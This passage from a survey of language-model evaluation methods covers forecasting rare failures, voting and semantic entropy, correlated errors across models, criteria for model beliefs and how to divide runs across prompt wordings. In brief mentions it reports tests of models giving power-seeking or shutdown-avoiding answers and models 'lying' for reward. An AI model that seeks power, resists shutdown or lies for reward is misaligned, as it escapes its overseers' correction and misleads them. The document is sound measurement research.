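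In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event from prompts and replies alone, by breaking it into more common steps. For example, suppose one prompt in ten leads to a long reply, one in ten of those leads to a much longer one, and so on. After five such steps, the probability is one in 100,000, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of about 10%.

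Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies, in some cases with as few as 200 runs. As in Wu and Hilton's study, they used greedy decoding, so only the choice of prompt was random. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built with another model, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

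### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Two prompts that produced no failures in testing can have very different failure probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict the failure probability of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

One way to forecast rare failures is to measure each test prompt's probability of producing the behavior and see how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. In the model used for the forecast, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10^-8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^-1 for 100,000. Running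 each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other replies with the same meaning. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether any prompt would cause the behavior more than half the time.

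The method also worked without hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They note that the model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behavior in open-ended conversations.

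The forecast relies on the ten riskiest test prompts and assumes that deployment will bring more of the same kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a test can miss a rare kind. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, but a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The model's responses to the other test prompts may not help predict how it responds to these.

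They also tested forecasts in practice, using real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it doesn't help an evaluator who only wants to measure an existing one.

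Rewording a prompt can matter as much as using a new kind of prompt. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without changing their meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful reply sometimes rose or fell by several orders of magnitude. The 0.3% bound set by a thousand refusals of one wording therefore doesn't apply to its paraphrases.

An evaluator with a limited budget also has to decide which prompts to run more often. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies whether evaluators can use a few initial runs and similarities between prompts to identify the prompts most worth repeating. Larsen's results suggest this could save many runs when the goal is to find borderline responses. A few runs per request would have pointed to copyright as the category to examine more closely, while further runs on self-harm would mostly have produced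 more refusals.

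## Does a repeated answer mean a correct or believed one?

If a model gives the same answer to a prompt in enough runs, an evaluator can be confident that it will keep giving that answer to that prompt. She may also want to conclude that the answer is correct, or that the model in some sense believes it. Agreement is evidence that the answer is correct, because on questions with a known answer, models are right more often when their samples agree.

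### Voting and semantic entropy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this pattern into a method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sample several step-by-step solutions from the model and take the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

One of their examples concerns Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled solutions gave the right answer, 25 miles, by different methods. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that.

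*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's sampled answers to estimate how uncertain it is. A second program groups the answers that imply each other, so "25 miles" and "He rode 25 miles" count as one answer. The *semantic entropy* is the entropy over these groups rather than over the exact texts.

In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the samples. The table shows the results of both methods on three invented sets of ten answers to Henry's problem.

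| Ten samples | Majority answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles (7), 40 miles (2), 45 miles (1) | 25 miles, correct | 0.80 |
| 25 miles (10) | 25 miles, correct | 0 |
| 40 miles (10) | 40 miles, wrong | 0 |

In the top row, voting corrects the greedy answer, and the entropy indicates that a single sample might be wrong. But neither voting nor entropy distinguishes the second row from the third.

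Both methods worked well on average. Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Farquhar and colleagues measured error detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples at T = 1, averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

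Wang and colleagues suggest that voting works because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority answer among 41 samples will be right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right about 10% of the time. More samples make the result more repeatable in both cases, but less accurate in the second.

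### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the case in the table's bottom row. They call a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 samples at T = 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer, and an *inconsistent error* if any sample differs in meaning.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The larger models therefore gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to repeat the ones they gave.

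Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each type of error from correct answers. One was a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal values whether its answer is wrong. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
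| Average token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe of the model itself | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails here partly because of how these errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so their semantic entropy should be close to zero, and no correct answer can score below zero. If every such error and 80% of the correct answers have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.40, because a tie counts as half a success. The other methods' lower scores are more informative, particularly the probe's, because the definition doesn't require the probe to do worse on errors that the model repeats.

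A temperature of 0.5 is also a weak test of stability because it makes the most likely answer more frequent. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 80% at T = 1 and there is only one alternative, all 15 samples will match about 40% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 3.5% of the time at T = 1. At a higher temperature, some of these errors would probably have counted as inconsistent, and the trend with model size might have been different.

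Repeated errors also occur at T = 1. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected at that temperature, with 50 samples per question in each test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of the tests. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement tests.

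GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82% on average), but its majority answers were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). Across all the models and tests, agreement had a weak to moderate positive correlation with correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and took 50 samples in each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Some repeated "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, every model tested chose D although the key listed B.

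### Can a second model catch the error?

More samples from the same model can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time, but another model may not share that mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a probe to detect errors from the second model's internal values as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's own internal values raised detection scores on self-consistent errors for all four models tested.

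Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes a stronger case for using several models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and a vote among them was right on 36.7%. Liu then had four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, solve each problem once, and used their most common answer to choose among the 12 solutions. The chosen solution was right on 56.7% of the problems, the highest share possible, because all 12 solutions were wrong on the rest. The four models' most common answer, when not limited to those solutions, was right on 70.0%. In another comparison, a panel of four models that each answered once beat a vote over 32 samples from one model.

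The advantage was much smaller on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Liu also found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but never on AIME.

Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to the multiple-choice format, which limits the number of possible wrong answers. That can't be the main reason, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and GPQA questions have only four. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all agree about once in 700 cases. Shared misconceptions are a more likely cause. Scoring problems may also have contributed, since the panel's 46% accuracy on MMLU-Pro is low for models of this kind.

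Other studies also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

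Two models with different names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, which is a share of all the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. If the second model were wrong on 16% of these questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Disagreement between the models can therefore expose many errors, even if agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

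Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

rate of shared errors = p1 p2 + ρ sqrt(p1(1 - p1) p2(1 - p2))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the share accepted by both would be 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it more, to 6.8%.

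Gorbett and colleagues measured these two average correlations with one type of probe, finding 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the shared-error rate was slightly higher across families. An evaluator choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy at least as much as who developed it. The models in this study judged each claim without reasoning first, so the rates may differ for models that do.

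Adding models brings diminishing returns. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

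The question about car bans has no answer key. If a second model also answers "yes" every time, that shows the two models agree, but both may have learned the answer from similar text, or both may favor the first option.

### What a belief requires

A model can repeat a false answer for several reasons, and not all of them involve a false belief. Farquhar and colleagues mention misconceptions learned from training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A learned misconception looks most like a false belief, while a model that "lies" would be repeating something that conflicts with its own information. Samples of the answer alone can't show which of these reasons applies.

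Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. They are looking for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the model marks a claim as true or false and uses that mark to decide what to write. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should be right about most claims on which we would expect the model to be right.
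- **Coherence:** it should treat sentences with the same meaning alike, and a sentence and its negation as opposites.
- **Uniformity:** it should work the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on it. We can let a person choose between a bet that pays a dollar if one claim is true and a bet that pays a dollar if another is, and her choice suggests which claim she thinks is more likely. A language model can't collect the money, and we don't know whether it would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behavior too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That argument has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives evaluators more behavior to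 examine.

Sampling one prompt repeatedly tests only the most basic part of coherence, which is giving the same answer to the same sentence. It also tests this only in what the model writes, while the four requirements apply to the model's internal state.

Testing accuracy requires questions with settled answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from such a test, and the same reason would rule out a claim about car bans. A researcher would first have to develop a method on settled facts and then apply it to contested claims.

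That step is risky because a method can be accurate for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France," accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not simply been detecting truth.

Checking whether a model's answers are coherent requires comparing its answers to different questions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models about every pair of items in a set, such as which of the two came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer must be wrong, but it could still give the same three answers in every one of 80 runs.

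None of the twelve models tested was fully coherent. For one set of 20 ancient items, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 13.7%, where 0% means all its answers fit a single order. DeepSeek-R1, given a few facts about a family, inferred that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. Newer models may do better on such simple tasks, but resampling a single question would not show whether they do.

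Coherent answers can still be false. Gorbett and colleagues paired opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this error can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But if a model accepts only the false claim, it doesn't contradict itself, and the test misses the error. On three sets of claims, after a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes," contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared.

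Coherence also doesn't show that a model is tracking truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent too. A model might consistently support car bans and oppose keeping city centers open to cars, because it reproduces the most common position in its training text.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day picks the umbrella. The researcher then shifts its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true toward false. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence it was relying on the representation.

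Tan and colleagues' probe results show why this requirement matters. When all of a model's samples gave the same wrong answer, a probe of its internal values could still partly separate these errors from correct answers. The model therefore contained some information related to the errors that never appeared in its answers, but this doesn't mean it believed something else. The probe may have learned to recognize difficult questions, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether the model used the information.

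An evaluator who can't see inside a model can at least check whether its stated view affects how it does other tasks. If the model always supports a car ban when asked but puts many parking garages in its plans for a city center, its repeated answer explains little about its behavior.

Eighty matching runs don't show that a model has beliefs that last from one day to the next, as people's beliefs tend to. A model without a memory of earlier conversations starts every run in the same state, so the runs are more like asking 80 identical copies at one moment than asking one person on 80 days. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, but they suggest that some should at least survive new information within a conversation. The evaluator could test this by continuing the conversation after the first "yes."

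## How does variation between runs compare with variation between prompts?

An evaluator who is limited to 80 runs could ask one question about car bans 80 times, or write 80 versions of the question and ask each once. The better choice depends on what she wants to conclude, and on how much the model's answers vary between runs of one version and between versions.

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for problems like this. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set it out in 1972, and language testers have long used it to study human graders. When several examiners grade the same students' essays, the grades differ partly because some students write better, partly because some examiners are stricter, and partly because examiners disagree about particular essays. The method estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of the grades, then predicts how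 reliable the average grade would be with more examiners.

The results of testing a language model can vary with the test questions, the wording of the prompt, the model, the judge that labels the responses, and the individual run. Which of these sources of variation count as error depends on the conclusion the evaluator draws. If she claims only that one prompt produces "yes," the model's responses to other wordings don't matter. If she claims that the model favors car bans, differences between wordings are a source of error, and repeating one wording can't reduce that error.

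### A worked example with simulated data

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory with simulated ratings. In the example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for an extension, and three models grade how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5. Each model grades every request five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, which makes 7,200 ratings. Kishore chose the variances and generated the ratings from them, so the numbers show how the method works but don't describe any real model.

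A typical reliability check would compare the five runs of each combination of model and wording. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement), was .91 to .94 across the 12 combinations. But runs of the same combination share any error that comes from its wording or model.

To include these errors, Kishore calculates the *relative error variance*, which covers everything that could change how the requests rank:

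relative error variance = V_prompt / n_p + V_model / n_m + V_both / (n_p × n_m) + V_run / (n_p × n_m × n_r)

Here n_p is the number of prompts, n_m the number of models, and n_r the number of runs of each combination of prompt and model. V_prompt measures how much the ranking of the requests depends on the prompt's wording, and V_model how much it depends on the model. V_both covers differences specific to one combination, and V_run covers differences between runs. A model that grades every request half a point too low adds nothing to this error, because the ranking stays the same.

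The *generalizability coefficient* compares this error with V_request, the variance between requests that holds across prompts and models:

coefficient = V_request / (V_request + relative error variance)

In the simulated data, V_request is 1.089, V_prompt 0.052, V_model 0.154, V_both 0.072 and V_run 0.108. With one prompt, one model and one run, the error variance is the sum of the last four, 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or .74. Running the same combination five times divides only V_run by five, which raises the coefficient to .78. An unlimited number of runs would raise it only to .80.

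| Prompts | Models | Runs of each combination | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 |

Two prompts and two models reach .88 with four calls per request, one fewer than the five repeated runs that reach only .78.

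The agreement between runs looked so high because V_prompt, V_model and V_both stay the same from run to run, so the calculation counts them as real differences between the requests. This gives (1.089 + 0.278) / 1.475 = .93.

The coefficient also depends on which models the conclusion covers. With four prompts, three models and one run of each combination, it is .93 if the three models represent capable models in general, but .98 if the evaluator only wants to know how these three would grade. The car-ban evaluator is studying a single model, so she needs to sample wordings but not other models.

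Ratings can have a high coefficient and still be wrong. Kishore gave all three models a bias toward longer requests, and because the bias was the same for every prompt and model, it was included in the coefficient as signal. Estimates from a few prompts or models are also imprecise. With three models, the 95% interval for the variance in their strictness ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings.

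### Which source is largest in real tests?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same theory to the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three judge models decided whether 141 responses from four chat models were safe. Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature, and ran each combination repeatedly.

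The judges were by far the largest source of uncertainty in the average safety score. Differences in their overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from changes in wording that affected some judges more than others. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature contributed almost nothing.

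In these percentages, "wording" means the judge's instructions, so they don't show what would happen if the evaluator reworded the requests to the chat models. They also describe the average over thousands of verdicts, in which random differences between runs mostly cancel out. Messing notes that the variance between runs is large for a single response, which fits Tamba's finding that a grader can change its verdict on borderline items.

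Temperature also mattered little in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which used judge models to score how well AI agents used software tools. Changing the judge's temperature moved its agreement with a rule-based score by at most 0.25 percentage points. More structured grading instructions raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent. The benefit was smaller for another pairing, and it reversed on hard tasks.

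In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) instead varied the prompt given to the tested model. They had five small Llama and Qwen models answer multiple-choice questions while playing 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person. They tested 48 settings, which combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). The way the question was presented caused the most instability, and temperature usually caused the least.

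Their results also show that average accuracy can differ little between settings even when the model gets different questions right. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy differed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points between two settings. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 47% correctly in all 48. Sixteen of the settings used T = 1, so ordinary sampling variation accounts for some of these changes.

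The largest source of variation can differ even between two measurements of the same responses. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They scored how original the ideas were and counted how many each response contained.

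| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt explained more than three times as much of the variance in originality as repeated runs did, but only an eighth as much of the variance in the number of ideas. Several prompts were meant to make the ideas more original, for example by giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas, but none of the prompts was meant to change how many ideas it gave. An evaluator who measured only the number of ideas would have concluded that the prompt hardly matters.

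### When different samples are different prompts

The word "sample" can mean a new run of the same prompt or a run of a new prompt, and confusing the two can lead to the wrong conclusion about temperature. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured the political neutrality of 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, the model wrote passages arguing for a position, arguing against it, and responding to a neutral request. A small classifier trained on the for and against passages then scored where each response to the neutral request fell between them.

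Differences between neutral passages in the same cell accounted for 88.0% of the variance in these scores. To test whether random sampling was responsible, Amayuelas and colleagues regenerated the neutral passages for five models at T = 0. The within-cell share was 86.8%, almost the same as the 87.3% for these models at T = 0.7.

Each of the ten passages in a cell came from a different prompt. One might ask for a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation, and another for a summary of arguments about international cooperation. The variance remained at T = 0 because the prompts differed. Greedy decoding would have removed nearly all of it if the passages had been repeated runs of one prompt.

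Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the spread reflects the model's sensitivity to the prompt. Much of it probably does, but the experiment can't show how much, because the greedy text for a prompt may not be typical of what the model would write at T = 0.7, and errors in the classifier's scores also add to the spread. Prompt effects that all the models shared explained at most 45.3% of the variance within cells. Running each prompt several times at T = 0.7 would separate the effect of the prompt from the variation between texts written from the same prompt.

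In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models for numerical estimates about subjects such as travel and personal finance, with ten wordings of each request and 25 responses to each wording. This let them separate the variance due to changes in what the user wants to know, changes in wording, and differences between responses to the same prompt.

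At T = 1, differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the largest part of the variation in the two smallest models. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced these differences, but the models still responded to changes in wording. Kishore likewise warns that low temperatures make runs agree more but don't reduce variance between prompts.

Low sensitivity to wording isn't always a good sign, because a model that gave the same estimate to every question would also be insensitive to wording. The two smallest models' estimates changed less with the wording than the larger models' did, but they also changed less when the user asked for something different. What the user wanted to know explained only about 20% of the variance in the smaller models' responses, compared with about 50% in the larger models'.

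### Which rewordings should count?

Variance between prompts depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Messing's analysis of the general-knowledge test MMLU is an extreme example. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. If he had included it and marked those responses wrong, wording would have explained 70% of the variance.

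Incomplete instructions can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that clearly stated the task and the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. The models were small, and clear instructions didn't always help on other kinds of tasks.

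Sometimes the variation between prompts comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings. With scoring based on the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between wordings. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Gemma-2 had been giving much the same answers in forms that the first method did not detect.

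Even when the scoring is sound, different kinds of rewording have very different effects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

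Romanou and colleagues report that changes in a question's wording account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each version of a question only once, so their estimate includes any ordinary variation between runs. Running each version several times would correct this.

An evaluator should therefore decide which wordings count before seeing the results. Kishore advises fixing the grading criteria first, then varying features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the instructions, and asking two experts to confirm that the versions are equivalent. The evaluator will underestimate the model's sensitivity if the versions are nearly identical, and overestimate it if they change the question. "Should the city close its center to private cars?" is a fair rewording of the question about a ban. "Should the city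 ban private cars to protect children from pollution?" adds an argument, so a different answer wouldn't mean the model was inconsistent.

The right set of prompt variations also depends on the claim. Typos belong in a test that predicts how a model will respond to hurried users, but they are less relevant to a claim about the views it expresses when questions are clearly written. Tests of either kind should vary the order of the answer options, as the reversed political question in an earlier section showed.

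### These questions or similar ones?

The items in a benchmark are also a sample, so an evaluator has to decide whether her conclusion extends beyond them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as NIST AI 800-3.

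The two kinds of accuracy have the same best estimate in the simplest case, the average score, but they differ in how uncertain it is. Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one R times. V_within is the average variance between answers to the same question, and V_between is the variance in how often the model gets different questions right. The variance of the average score is then

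benchmark accuracy: V_within / (n × R)

generalized accuracy: V_between / n + V_within / (n × R)

More runs per question reduce only the error from V_within. Suppose a model scores 83% on each of two tests of 100 questions. On the first test, it has an 83% chance of getting any question right. On the second, it always gets the same 83 questions right and the other 17 wrong. With one run per question, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is 3.8 percentage points on both tests. Ten runs per question would reduce this to 1.2 points on the first test but leave it at 3.8 on the second, where only adding questions would reduce it. One run is enough to know the model's benchmark accuracy on the second test exactly.

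NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, describes a milder version of this contrast in two real tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task asked about simple tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question.

Keller and colleagues estimate these quantities with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that can handle right-or-wrong answers and treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. The regression estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, although it makes more assumptions about the data. If every run uses the same wording, neither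 V_within nor V_between includes the effect of rewording the questions.

Repeated runs are more valuable when the evaluator compares two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that the variance between runs was usually larger than the variance between questions in such comparisons. As in the paired comparison of two temperatures, most of the effect of question difficulty cancels out, while the random variation between runs remains.

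According to Wang, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points on the programming test HumanEval for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their results as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

But intervals based only on repeated runs can be much too narrow for claims about similar questions or other test conditions. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, are based on reruns of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

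### How to spend the next call

For the question about car bans, there is only one model and the evaluator can label the answers herself, so the main sources of error are the wording and the individual run. The variance of her estimate of how often the model answers "yes" is

V_prompt / n_p + V_run / (n_p × n_r)

The product n_p × n_r is her total number of runs, so with a budget of 80, the second term is V_run / 80 however she divides the runs among wordings. Only the first term depends on that division, and it is smallest when every run uses a new wording.

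Suppose the model answers "yes" 70% of the time on average across all reasonable wordings, and this rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. V_prompt is then 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.17 for V_run.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the "yes" rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20.5 points |
| 4 | 20 | 11.0 points |
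| 20 | 4 | 6.4 points |
| 80 | 1 | 5.1 points |

If the evaluator used only one wording, she wouldn't notice how large the error is. Her standard error, calculated from the 80 runs alone, would be at most 5.6 points, and it would be zero if all 80 answers matched.

More data can make an interval calculated from one judge and one wording less trustworthy. Messing calculated 95% intervals this way by resampling judges' ratings of 4,676 comparisons between chatbots. With samples of 100 comparisons, a reasonable share of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings, but with samples of 2,000, only 78% did. The additional data had narrowed each interval around the result for its particular judge and wording.

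If the evaluator runs each wording only once, she can't tell whether two wordings got different answers by chance. She should therefore start with a few runs of each of several wordings to estimate the variance between runs and between wordings, then use further calls to sample the largest source of variance that her claim has to generalize over. For a claim about the model's view of car bans, this usually means trying new wordings. If she wants to know how the model will respond to one fixed prompt in a product, wording isn't a source of error, so she should repeat that prompt, especially if she is looking for rare failures.

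The same reasoning applies to tests with more sources of variance. In Messing's safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and three judges, with eight runs of each combination, cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error only a little further. On MMLU, where questions were the largest source of variance, repeating every call three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added questions until none were left and then added wordings.

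When a judge model grades long responses, the evaluator can also choose between generating new responses and regrading the old ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that the variance between new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between repeated gradings, so it recommends prioritizing new responses. For evaluators who do repeat gradings, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes allocating them according to how much each response's scores vary.

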